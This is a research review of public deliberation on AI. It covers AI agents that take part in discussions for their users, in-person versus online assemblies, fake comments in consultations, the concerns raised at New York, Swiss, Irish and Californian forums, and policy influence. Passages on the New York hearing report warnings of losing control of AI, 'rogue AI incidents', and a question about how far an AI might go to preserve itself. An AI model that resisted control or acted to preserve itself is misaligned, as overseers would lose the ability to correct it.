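*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website that lets agents join discussions without asking their users each time. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges it knows the user's views well enough. It writes an opinion, ranks the group statements that agents have proposed, and may propose one itself. The software picks a winner using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time by how many agents prefer each. The agents do not talk to each other directly.

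By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity score 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar.

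The models were probably filling gaps in their notes with their own usual answers. The evidence is limited because only 33 of the opinions in this comparison followed an interview on the topic, and the users interviewed may have had more varied views to begin with.

The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between being specific and representing everyone, but their judges disagreed about this. Where the judges reached a clear verdict, one thought the specific statement represented the agent better than a plain AI summary in 26 per cent of cases, and the other in 87 per cent.

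Users can change or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked. Correcting an agent's notes affects only its future opinions, so an agent that writes often can leave many mistakes uncorrected.

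### Wider reach, unequal influence

The main argument for agents is that they save people time, since a short interview is much easier to fit around a job than a ten-hour hearing or four days at an assembly. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could join technical discussions that people would need training to follow, or discussions that use confidential information from companies and governments. Their experiment tested neither use. Confidential discussions would also be harder to trust, because people might not be able to read what their agents had said.

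Using agents does not remove self-selection, even when people are chosen by lottery, because they still have to agree to the interview. Some people would also be better than others at instructing their agents, a skill *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls "machine fluency". In its experimental marketplace, people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them, and the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared.

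Supervising an agent can help as well. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents in negotiation games earned 13.7 per cent more on average when the user took part than when the agents worked alone. Consulting the user only at the start raised earnings by 7.0 per cent. If deliberation works the same way, people with free time to supervise their agents will keep some of the advantage that agents were supposed to remove.

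The evidence on instructions is mixed. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once the researchers allowed for higher asking prices. Anthis and colleagues, however, found that less cooperative agents had more influence. The results may differ because a stubborn seller can lose a sale, while the Policy Writer tries to include everyone's demands. The Anthis experiment was also much larger, so it could detect smaller effects.

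The choice of model made a clearer difference in Anthropic's market, where the median price was $12. For the same item, agents using the stronger of two models got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and rated their deals as equally fair. A public consultation could have the same problem if people brought their own agents. High fairness ratings, like those in the 746-person study, therefore do not prove that everyone had equal influence.

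Giving everyone the same model would deal with that inequality, but it might push every agent towards the model's own biases. In debates between agents with party roles, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that Republican agents shifted more than others, which suggests that the models were biased towards the Democrats. In standard mathematical models of group opinion, members move towards an average of one another's views, so the group cannot end up outside the range where it began. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that groups of agents using some families of language model did end up outside it. For example, five people who want to spend between 10 and 30 per cent of a budget on one item might have agents that settle on 40 per cent.

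### What people lose by not taking part

Enríquez and colleagues object to delegating deliberation to AI agents, even if the agents are accurate. They argue that AI should help citizens deliberate rather than do it for them, because people gain greater empathy, better-considered views and other benefits by taking part. People who rely on AI to form their opinions may also become worse at reasoning for themselves. An agreement between agents would lack the "civic learning" that, in their view, makes agreement valuable.

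In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. The difference is statistically significant but small, which might suggest that people lose little by delegating. However, participants followed their agents' discussions and answered questions after each round, whereas a Habermolt user may not know that a discussion is happening. The experiment also had no comparison group that answered the budget question twice with nothing in between, so some of the change may only reflect people giving slightly different answers the second time.

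Enríquez and colleagues suggest requiring people to approve what AI writes for them. Habermolt's experience suggests that organisers cannot rely on people to check voluntarily. An agent could instead report the best argument against its user's position and ask whether to change it. That would preserve some of the learning, but it would take some of the time the agent was meant to save.

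## Does meeting in person rather than online change the result?

Meeting in person seems to affect how far people's opinions move more than the direction they move in. In the best experiment so far, people who met in person changed their opinions in the same direction as people who met on Zoom, but by more. The in-person group also enjoyed the discussion more, though they did not learn more.

### What a fair test needs

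An open hearing and an online panel chosen by lottery differ in much more than the setting, so comparing them cannot isolate the setting's effect. For a fair test, researchers would recruit one group, randomly assign people to meet in person or online, and give everyone the same question, materials and time.

Without random assignment, people choose the setting that suits them. *Online versus face-to-face deliberation* surveyed Americans who said they had deliberated online, in person or both, and found several differences between the settings. Some of these may come from the kind of people who prefer to deliberate online.

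Random assignment can't isolate the effect of meeting in person if other things vary along with the setting. Carman (2015) describes an American trial that randomly assigned people to one of four methods of deliberating about medical evidence, or to a group that only read about it. The trial had 1,338 participants, according to American Institutes for Research's *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input on Issues in Healthcare*. But the methods differed in length as well as in how people met, so either could explain a difference in results between two methods.

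*Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaner test, held in Finland in November 2023. The organisers wrote to 30,000 people, and 2,333 volunteered. From these they selected participants to match the population on sex, age, education, language and electoral district. Each of the 671 people who took part spent a weekend discussing four proposals, two about drugs and two about fuel taxes. They were assigned by lot to a Helsinki hotel (200 people), Zoom (234) or the Stanford platform, which has no human moderator (237). The same moderators worked at the hotel and on Zoom, so comparing those two groups comes close to isolating the effect of meeting in person.

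The closest test on AI comes from Nesta, a British innovation foundation. In 2025 it held 36 workshops on AI in public services with 280 people. Half the workshops were online and half were in Newcastle, Birmingham or London, according to Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*. All lasted three and a half hours and used the same materials and core team of facilitators. Nesta explains elsewhere that participants considered two tools, one for analysing responses to government consultations and one for reducing social workers' paperwork.

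This test has two weaknesses. Nesta assigned people to workshops at random, but does not explain whether someone who lived far from the three cities could have been assigned to meet in person. Nesta also says that the people who met in person sat around a table and used tablets to watch videos and record their answers. The test therefore compared two versions of a digital process.

An American comparison from 2003 is even weaker evidence, because the organisers recruited the in-person and online participants separately. *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, 2004) compared a weekend meeting in Philadelphia with online groups that talked by voice for an hour twice a week over four weeks.

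### Opinions and knowledge

The table shows the main Finnish results. The opinion changes are in points on a 0–10 scale, calculated from averages that Jäske (2024) presented in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*. The satisfaction figures come from Grönlund and colleagues.

| | Hotel | Zoom | Automated platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised drug rooms | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Legalise cannabis | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
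| Keep fuel prices reasonable | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Abolish a tax on diesel vehicles | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 30% → 54% | 32% → 58% | 31% → 51% |
| "Very satisfied" with the event | 70% | 46% | 39% |

Opinion moved in the same direction in all three settings, and furthest at the hotel on every proposal. The average change was about 1.5 points at the hotel, 1.0 on Zoom and 0.8 on the automated platform. Jäske presented the averages before the statistical analysis was complete, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

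Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, call the differences slight and conclude that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall. That is fair for the direction of change, but it understates the difference on fuel prices. Although the groups started only half a point apart, the hotel group ended at 5.2, close to the midpoint, and the automated groups ended at 7.1, still clearly in favour. A parliament could easily read those as two different answers.

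The 2003 comparison also found that opinions moved in the same general direction in person and online. Of nine measures of opinion, seven changed significantly in Philadelphia and six changed significantly online. None moved significantly in opposite directions, but the size of the change differed significantly on eight.

On AI, Nesta found no significant difference between meeting in person and online. Attitudes such as trust in public-sector AI and comfort with it rose by similar amounts in both settings, averaging 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Nesta argues that any difference it missed is probably small, because the experiment could detect a gap of half a point in enjoyment. This does not quite follow, because people rated enjoyment out of 10, and half a point is a much bigger gap on a five-point scale. Nesta also developed the platform it was testing, so an independent repeat would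 be useful.

The evidence on learning is more favourable to online discussion than it used to be. In 2003 the share of correct answers rose by about 12 percentage points among people who met in person in Philadelphia and 4 points among those who met online. In Finland, two decades later, it rose by 24 points in person at the hotel and 26 on Zoom. The earlier online groups had no video and met in short sessions on either side of the Christmas holidays, which may explain much of the 2003 gap.

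Finns who met at the hotel changed their opinions about 50% more than those on Zoom but didn't learn more, at least as measured by eight factual questions. The hotel group may have listened more carefully to each other, or found it harder to disagree with someone sitting beside them. Participants across the three settings reported little pressure to agree, rating it 2.1 out of 10, but people don't always notice such pressure.

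A larger change of opinion is not necessarily a better one, and the American study gives some reason to worry about conformity. Opinions within the small groups drew closer together about 73 per cent of the time in person and 64 per cent online. Changes of opinion were also more closely tied to knowledge in the online groups. Luskin and colleagues suspect that timing played a part, because the Philadelphia weekend fell just before the decision to invade Iraq and the discussion there seemed more partisan.

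### Speaking, listening and trust

Participants liked meeting in person more than meeting online. Nesta's participants rated their enjoyment at 9.26 out of 10 in person and 8.75 online. In Finland, far more people were *very* satisfied at the hotel than on Zoom, although the shares who were very or fairly satisfied were similar, at 95 and 93 per cent.

Whether people feel heard may depend more on having a human moderator than on meeting in person. Jäske reports that participants on the automated platform were the least likely to feel that others had listened to them, that they had dared to say what they really thought, or that the moderation was even-handed. The differences between the Zoom groups and the in-person groups at the hotel were smaller. An organiser who moves a discussion online and removes the moderators at the same time may blame the online format for complaints caused by the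 lack of moderators.

None of this measures who actually spoke. The Finnish participants rated their own chance to speak at 9.3 out of 10, but a shy person may be content with one short turn while a confident one talks for ten minutes. Online platforms can time every turn, whereas in a room someone has to record the discussion and code it. In laboratory work by Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg, women spoke much less than men in groups that met in person, decided by majority vote and included few women. An organiser could change the mix of people or the voting rule in either setting, so going online is not the only remedy.

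The effect on trust between participants is less clear. Grönlund and colleagues report that participants at the Finnish hotel gained more understanding of other people's perspectives than those online, but this is not quite the same as trusting those people. Kim, Dale and Tsoir note in a study of Meta's online forum on AI chatbots that research on whether deliberation builds trust at all has had mixed results.

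Breaks at in-person meetings probably help. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the Stanford platform and so have reason to defend online deliberation, admit that people form bonds over coffee and shared meals in ways the team has not managed to reproduce online.

### Attendance and cost

Jäske reports few absences from the Finnish event. Yet figures from Gelauff and colleagues imply that people on the automated platform spent about 3.5 of the planned 5.8 hours in its discussion rooms. Early finishes may again explain part of the gap. The platform recorded 266 people assigned to a room, while the organisers counted 237 participants.

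The hotel group was the smallest of the three, perhaps because people assigned to it were more likely to pull out, or just because the organisers had fewer places there. If people with young children dropped out of the hotel group but stayed in the others, part of the difference between the settings would come from who remained in each group.

Online discussion is cheaper, mainly because participants don't need lodging. Luskin and colleagues put the cost of gathering a national sample in one place at six figures in dollars, and sometimes seven. In Finland, every participant received 200 euros, and those who met at the hotel also had their travel, room and meals paid for. If those extras came to 250 euros per person (an invented figure), each hotel participant would cost 450 euros and each online participant 200, so the same budget would cover more than twice as many people online.

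The saving on the whole event is smaller because the organisers still have to send 30,000 letters, prepare balanced materials and find experts. Dropping the human moderators saves more. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* quotes Herne calling the automated version "considerably less expensive", but participants liked that version least.

### Who can reach a room, and who can reach a screen

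Randomly assigning people to meet in person or online shows how the setting affects people who have already agreed to take part, but not who would have accepted an invitation to meet at a hotel and refused a video call, or the reverse.

A weekend away is difficult for someone who works on Saturdays or looks after a parent. Online organisers can spread the discussion over several weekday evenings, and people with health or mobility problems can take part from home. But Gelauff and colleagues point out that some people have no quiet place to talk at home, and that others struggle with the technology or have an impairment that the software doesn't accommodate. Someone who shares a flat with five others might find it much easier to attend in person at a hotel.

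Organisers can pay to remove some of these barriers. About a third of the online participants in 2003 had no home computer with internet access, so the organisers gave them one, according to Stanford University's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues*. The organisers also had participants speak instead of type because they worried that text would put off people who read and write less easily. Platforms such as Polis, which rely on written statements, still have that problem.

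One online participant in 2003 was 95 per cent blind. She could take part from home and said she did not often get to talk to others in this way, but she couldn't see the queue of speakers, so her husband had to tell her when it was her turn. A moderator who read out the next name would have solved this.

Language creates difficulties in both settings. The Finnish event offered small groups in Finnish and Swedish, but the expert sessions were in Finnish, with questions allowed in either language. Only 36 of the 671 participants spoke Swedish as their first language. Members of such a small minority may live far apart, and a video call can bring ten of them together without anyone having to cross the country.

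### Hearings by video

Holding a public meeting online saves people the journey, but it may not bring in different speakers. *Still Muted* (Einstein and colleagues, 2023) followed up the same team's study of Massachusetts housing meetings after the pandemic had moved meetings online. It found that the speakers were still unrepresentative in much the same ways. The pandemic changed many other things at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of moving online. But the finding makes sense, since a video link doesn't help people who never hear about the meeting or don't think anyone will listen to them.

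Remote hearings also make it easier to testify for witnesses who already received plenty of invitations. Schweikert reports in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* that the Illinois Senate held two virtual hearings in April 2026 on nearly 50 bills, most of them about AI and its effects on areas such as privacy and education. One witness was a law professor at Yale, almost a thousand miles from the Illinois capital.

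At a regional hearing like Wisconsin's, lawmakers can do things they can't do over a video link, such as standing outside a proposed data centre and learning how close the nearest houses are to the road, or talking in the corridor to a nurse who came only to listen. Luskin and colleagues observe that people who meet in person keep talking over meals and drinks, while online discussion ends with the session.

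This benefit depends on how the lawmakers spend the day. If they only hear three-minute statements and then leave, residents might as well have testified by video. The Finnish participants at the hotel spent a weekend in groups of about ten, which is very different from an ordinary hearing, so their results offer little support for moving a hearing to another town.

### Fake participants

Open online processes are easy to flood. The best-measured case is the American consultation on internet regulation in 2017. *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by the New York Attorney General's office, found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. On the other side, one college student submitted about 7.7 million using made-up identities.

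Those comments were repetitive enough for investigators to spot patterns, but AI makes this harder. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal government's website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. When he asked people to tell such comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. Today's models write far better than the one he used.

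A comment written with AI can still be genuine. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot to tidy up her complaint, and an agency that rejected every comment with signs of AI would lose it. The agency needs to know whether a real person is behind the comment and agrees with it.

Fake supporters can turn up in person too. In 2017 a firm working for the local utility paid actors to attend New Orleans City Council hearings and support a new gas power plant. The council later fined the utility $5 million. But each actor had to be hired and sit through the meeting, so the campaign involved dozens of people rather than millions.

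A lottery protects an online process from fake participants better than video checks do. The Finnish organisers drew people at random and sent them invitations by post, and the online participants appeared on video under their own names. An impostor could perhaps pass the video check with generated video, but anyone who wanted to add a thousand invented citizens would first have to intercept a thousand letters and then have those citizens selected in the draw.

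## Which concerns about AI does each method bring out?

Witnesses at the New York hearings talked mostly about harm that AI had done or might do. The Swiss and Irish assemblies asked for training, oversight and public money, and Californians who took part online wanted the state to hold AI companies accountable. Much of the difference seems to come from what the organisers asked, whom they heard and what form the answers took. Nobody can tell from these cases whether meeting in person itself had an effect.

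The table sorts what people said into nine categories. A dash means the source named at the top of the column contains no testimony, proposal or theme in that category.

| Concern | New York City hearing | New York Senate hearing | Swiss assembly | Irish jury | Engaged California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | NYC Public Advocate, unless the entry names another | Gonzalez | EPFL AI Center | The Irish Times | *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* |
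| Jobs and pay | Training for workers in exposed jobs | About 1,500 city vacancies left open in the hope that AI will do the work | A tax on providers that cause lasting job losses | AI should work alongside people, never replace them | – |
| Children and chatbots | Suicides, and violence planned with chatbots | Chatbots that push vulnerable users towards self-harm | Lessons on AI's dangers from childhood | – | – |
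| Surveillance and privacy | Stronger data privacy | Software that tracks and scores workers | Lessons on data protection | Laws against misuse of health data | – |
| Discrimination | – | Biased tools for hiring, housing and lending | Equal access to AI | – | Tests for bias before release |
| Data centres and energy bills | Data centres' effects on nearby communities | – | Public information on AI's ecological effects | – | Protection from AI's demand for resources |
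| Misinformation | Scams that copy a real person's likeness | AI-generated election misinformation | A label for work made by humans | – | – |
| Health and education | Public education about AI | Software that denies insurance claims | Training for all ages | A regulator for AI in healthcare | – |
| Corporate power | Profits from copyrighted work | Independent audits and a right to sue | A right for authors to refuse AI's use of their work | Penalties for breaking the rules | Accountability for harm |
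| Loss of human control | ABC News: possible human extinction | – | A limit on AI's autonomous decisions, in the preamble only | Plans for when AI systems fail | – |

A dash means different things in different columns. Gonzalez's report covers every witness, so a dash in that column is good evidence that the subject hardly came up. California's announcement gives only the three leading themes and a few remarks, so a subject with a dash may have ranked fourth. The New York City column is based mostly on one official's statement, although the hearing lasted ten hours.

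### Catastrophe and everyday harm at the hearings

Former AI company employees opened New York City's hearing with warnings of catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could lead to human extinction. ABC News reported that he and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies.

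The companies' representatives replied that their systems were already improving people's lives. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, then asked whether the companies had liability insurance for catastrophic risk. According to EPIC, none of the representatives could confirm that they did.

EPIC's lawyer urged the council to deal with the harm AI was already doing to New Yorkers. Jumaane Williams, the public advocate, listed examples in his statement. He said chatbots had helped people plan mass shootings, and others had made fake sexual images of women and girls. He also said companies had built data centres without regard for the people living nearby.

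Fears about the future and concerns about the present overlapped among the speakers. EPIC took the former employees' account of careless testing seriously. Williams criticised what he called "doomerism", but when he questioned the companies he brought up his conversation with Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself.

By contrast, Gonzalez's 49-page report on the State Senate's January hearing does not mention AI escaping human control. The committee was discussing a bill on high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job, a flat or medical treatment, and the witnesses mostly kept to that subject.

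The labour panel described work under constant measurement. Employers track broadband technicians by GPS and can discipline them for stopping to use the bathroom. Child-welfare staff in New York City had begun to question an algorithm that picks out families for investigation. An audit found that the city had trained it on data more than ten years old, and staff had no formal way to settle a disagreement with it. Some hospitals were considering replacing "sitters", who watch over patients, with AI.

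Later witnesses spoke about people who did not know that software was involved. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, described a woman in serious pain who lost her opioid prescription because a database had mixed up her record with her dog's and flagged her as likely to become addicted. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had worked on a support programme for job seekers in low-income areas. Because some applicants arrived late for work, the programme's software began to favour people who lived near the office, which excluded applicants from much of Queens and the Bronx.

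### What the assemblies asked for

The Swiss assembly's proposals read more like a government programme than a list of fears. Members wrote them under five headings. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although only 19 are numbered in the English version of its report.

Under the first heading, the role of the state, members proposed a new federal office for AI and lasting research funding. They also called for more research into AI's social and ethical effects, and for groups of politicians, experts and citizens to check that the national strategy was working.

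The second heading covered access and education. Schools, media and associations would teach people about AI, including its ecological effects and the risk of dependency, and pools of experts would help the cantons and regions do the same. Members also proposed local events, from festivals to interactive theatre, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and other activities. The funding proposal follows from their worry that people would lose touch with each other in an "all-AI" world, and no witness at the Senate hearing asked for anything similar.

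The members wanted protective measures and training before jobs disappeared. They asked unions and other umbrella organisations to spend part of their funds on retraining, and asked the government to adapt unemployment insurance. They also proposed taxing providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Two months later, a New York senator put a similar idea to industry witnesses, and none of them endorsed it.

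The fourth heading dealt with telling human work from AI's. Members proposed a federally recognized label for human-made work and stronger copyright, including a right for authors to refuse AI's use of their work. In the last group, they proposed lessons on scams and data protection, an independent body to audit AI, and a federal task force on cybercrime.

Very little of this concerns discrimination, which took up much of the Senate hearing, and loss of control is nearly absent too. The preamble to the proposals describes AI as a "good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on its power to make decisions by itself, but no proposal specifies who should set those limits or how.

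The Irish jury wanted a regulator that could issue licences and impose penalties, and a separate commissioner to take complaints from the public. It also wanted hospitals to have a plan for when an AI system fails. The Independent reported that jurors also asked for more money and training to help introduce AI, and for a national strategy for the next five years. Their main condition was that AI should always work alongside people.

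*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* reports that members of Australia's earlier jury on health care also welcomed clinical uses of AI, as long as strong governance was in place. Because two juries in different countries reached similar positions, it is less likely that either result came from one organiser's choice of speakers.

### Californians did not stick to the question

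California asked people how AI was affecting their work and, according to GovTech, what the government should do about it. The invitation from Engaged California (2026) also suggested some worries, such as whether entry-level jobs would disappear and whether AI would widen the wage gap, especially for people of colour. It mentioned ethics and privacy only at the end.

The three themes with the strongest support were accountability for AI companies, protection from AI's demand for resources, and rules on safe use. The invitation did not mention data centres, so participants must have brought them up themselves or met the subject in the live discussions. This makes the resources theme more informative about Californians' priorities than comments on jobs. Even if jobs had ranked first, the result would have shown very little about those priorities, because the state had asked about jobs.

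The announcement doesn't give the number of people behind each theme, so jobs may have come a close fourth or been far behind. The themes are also broad. A call-centre worker who wants the company that automated her job to pay for her retraining is worried about work, but her comment could easily count as "accountability".

The question about government may have encouraged this. Someone can be most afraid of losing their job and still think the state is better at fining companies than at saving jobs. The same people may therefore give somewhat different answers when asked what worries them and what they want the government to do.

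### How much the question explains

When the subject is narrow, the question participants are asked explains much about which concerns they raise. An Irish juror who was worried about deepfakes had no obvious place to say so. *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* (Evans, 2026) reports that New York lawmakers took testimony on AI in schools while considering a statewide policy. A count of the concerns at that hearing would put education first, whatever New Yorkers thought about AI in general.

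This explanation doesn't fully fit California, where participants drifted from the question. People can type anything into a text box, whereas the chair of a hearing can tell a witness to stay on the subject and an assembly's facilitators can steer a discussion back to it. The question probably has more influence when someone is there to keep people on it.

### Who was present, and who asked the questions

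The best evidence that the choice of speakers matters comes from differences within single hearings. At the New York City hearing on 5 October, the former AI company employees warned of extinction, while the privacy lawyer warned of harm already under way. All the speakers were answering the same invitation on the same day, so neither the question nor the news can explain the difference.

The Senate panels differed in the same way. Labour witnesses talked about surveillance and industry witnesses about the cost of audits. Erin Dupree, the witness for New York's hospitals, wanted strict rules for insurers, which she said deny about a quarter of inpatient claims. The rules would require a qualified clinician to make every denial and record the time spent on it. Her association opposed the bill's audit and reporting duties for hospitals. Her concern about insurers may be justified, but hospitals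 also lose money when insurers refuse to pay.

Lawmakers raised some of the concerns in the record. Senator Michelle Hinchey asked the industry panel about job losses, then put similar questions to organisations that use AI and to academics. The witness from the human resources association told her that AI could eliminate 22 million American jobs in five to ten years, or about 8.8 million once practical obstacles were taken into account. Without her questions, the report's chapter on industry would have much less about jobs. Counting how often a concern comes up at a hearing therefore partly measures what the lawmakers care about.

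### What was in the news

The New York City hearing followed several weeks of alarm about AI. In September, California's governor ordered new safety plans after a series of rogue AI incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Coxon's resignation had attracted worldwide attention, and within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. The Senate hearing, held in January before any of this, did not cover loss of control.

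That fits the idea that recent events put the subject on the agenda. But the January hearing also had no former AI company employees as witnesses and was about a specific bill, and either of those differences could be the reason instead.

The fear predates the events of 2026. In the survey held before the Swiss assembly of November 2025, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. News probably affects how many people feel such a fear, whether officials hold a hearing on it, and whom they invite.

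It is harder to tell when California's interest in data centres began. LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) reported that, soon after the safety order, Governor Newsom signed seven bills to make the industry cover its own costs, as voters turned against the industry. The questionnaire had closed on 2 July, so the September news cannot have influenced the written answers. It could have influenced the live discussions if some of them took place that late. Comparing the written comments with the discussions would help to show whether it did.

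### Stories, proposals and tick-boxes

The same group of people can put a different concern first depending on how they are asked to answer. The Swiss survey asked people how concerned they were about several problems, and later let them choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. The EPFL AI Center reports that 68 per cent of respondents chose privacy, but it gives the full results only as shares of all answers, so the other figures in the middle column are estimates from those shares.

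| Concern | Very or extremely concerned | Chose it as a priority | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% | Not offered | A task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | Not offered | A label for human-made work |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | 68% | Lessons on data protection |
| Uncontrollable AI | 63% | About 40% | Nothing specific |
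| Job losses | 59% | About 17% | Four proposals |
| Biased decisions | 50% | Not offered | Nothing specific |

Almost equal shares of people worried about jobs and about uncontrollable AI, but more than twice as many chose preventing "uncontrolled or dangerous AI" as chose preventing unemployment. The word "dangerous" may explain some of that gap, because it could also have attracted people who were thinking of hackers. The assembly then reversed the order, giving jobs their own heading and making no specific proposal on uncontrollable AI.

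The assembly's 40 members came from the survey's respondents, so this is the closest comparison available between a survey and an assembly. It is imperfect because the members heard experts first and most of them had jobs. On the third day, the members dropped one of their eight clusters of issues as a separate theme. The report doesn't name the dropped cluster, so it may have been loss of control.

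The need to write a proposal probably explains part of the reversal. Switzerland can change its unemployment insurance, and 40 people can draft a sentence asking for that in an afternoon. They would find it much harder to say what a small country should do about an uncontrollable system that an American company might build. A group that has to produce a practical proposal may leave out a serious worry because it can't think of a remedy.

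Personal stories favour concerns about harm that people have already experienced. The woman whose prescription depended on her dog's record makes one kind of error vivid, and a lawmaker will remember her. Nobody can give a first-hand account of human extinction, so witnesses who fear it have to argue from what they saw inside a company. Stories also give little indication of how common an error is, so Friedler also calculated that a system that was right 98 per cent of the time would still be wrong about some 400,000 people if the state applied it to every New Yorker.

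Assemblies can record concerns that don't fit into a proposal. Irish jurors voted on a list of shared values alongside their 25 recommendations, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation. The Swiss preamble served a similar purpose. But a minister looking for something to implement will probably go straight to the proposals.

### How the results compare with polls

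Polls suggest that California's three leading themes understate how many people worry about jobs. In an April 2026 poll described in DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work*, most Californians expected AI to reduce the number of good jobs and widen inequality. People who used AI at work were only slightly more optimistic. In PPIC's 2025 survey, *Californians and Their Economic Well-Being*, most employed residents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

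Privacy was among the most common worries in the Carnegie Endowment's survey of 1,601 Californian adults in the summer of 2025, along with spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. None of these is among the consultation's three leading themes, though "rules for safe use" could include them all. The consultation and the survey agree on that theme, since Carnegie's respondents wanted the government to make companies test their most advanced systems for safety.

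The Senate hearing gave discrimination far more attention than a poll of worries would suggest. Biased decisions ranked last among the six problems in the Swiss survey, though half of the respondents were still very concerned about them. In TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), a poll by an advocacy group, 73 per cent of Californians supported rules against discrimination. People can support rules against a problem that isn't one of their main worries. A low rank in a poll is also a poor reason to drop the subject from a hearing, because the people biased software rejects may be a small share of the population.

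It is harder to say whether the New York City hearing gave too much time to extinction. The Swiss figure of 63 per cent suggests that fear of losing control is common, but people can agree that a problem is concerning without thinking, as Coxon does, that it will probably happen. Swiss opinion in 2025 is also a poor guide to opinion in New York in October 2026.

DHM's poll does not show how all nine categories rank either. The results above concern the economy, so they show that worry about jobs is widespread but not that it exceeds worry about privacy or chatbots. A better benchmark would be a poll, run in the same month as the consultation, that asked a random sample about every category and had them choose between the categories.

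### Comparisons that need better data

New York's hearings and California's consultation differed in too many ways to show whether people raise different concerns in person than online. The Swiss assembly can't show this either because, unlike its online survey, its in-person discussions included experts and other citizens.

The number of times a concern comes up can't be reliably compared across methods. One union witness may pass on the complaints of hundreds of members, and one Californian comment may mention four subjects. An assembly's proposal has the approval of 40 people, but some of them may care about it only slightly.

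Researchers could improve on the table above without holding new events. New York City's full transcript is public, and California has released its raw comments. Two people could independently sort both into the same nine categories, noting who raised each concern and whether a lawmaker had asked about it. They could then compare only the remarks about jobs, for example, to see whether New Yorkers and Californians feared different things about work or wanted different remedies.

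## How much do the results change laws and policies?

Officials usually record what the public tells them about AI and sometimes answer it, but it is rarely possible to show that the input changed a law. New York City's council and California's governor have both approved AI measures after asking the public about the subject, but lawmakers had written some of the bills before they asked, and other groups were also lobbying over them. The best evidence that a consultation can change the law comes from Irish citizens' assemblies on marriage and abortion.

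### Four steps from input to influence

A politician may call a consultation influential because hundreds of people spoke, while a tenant who spoke at it may count only a new law. Such claims are easier to check when split into four steps:

1. The organiser recorded the input.
2. Officials answered it by explaining what they would do about it and why.
3. A law, rule or policy changed in the direction people had asked for.
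4. The change would probably not have happened otherwise.

The first three steps produce documents, but the fourth requires a judgement about what would have happened without the consultation. Suppose a bill gives tenants 30 days to challenge a decision made by software. Twelve tenants tell a hearing that they need 60 days, and the final law gives them 60. The tenants may have persuaded the council, the bill's sponsor may have already planned to settle on 60, or the mayor's office may have asked for it in private.

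Governments also tend to consult people on subjects where they already intend to act, so new laws would follow many consultations even if nobody read the answers. Asking officials can't establish whether the answers influenced them, because they have good reason to credit the public for a popular decision.

If only one group asks for something unusual, such as a particular definition, and it appears in the next draft, that is better evidence of influence because coincidence is less likely. Researchers can also compare similar cities, only some of which held a hearing.

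The third step can miss influence. If a witness persuades lawmakers not to weaken a clause, the text contains no evidence of this because the clause stays the same.

### Did New York's hearings change its bills?

New York City's council members had bills ready before the October 2026 hearing. Gioino (2026) reported on them ten days earlier in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. One proposal would test rewards for AI whistleblowers, according to WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI*. If the council adopts the rewards, that alone won't show that the former AI company employees persuaded it at the hearing, because they may have influenced it earlier by speaking to the press.

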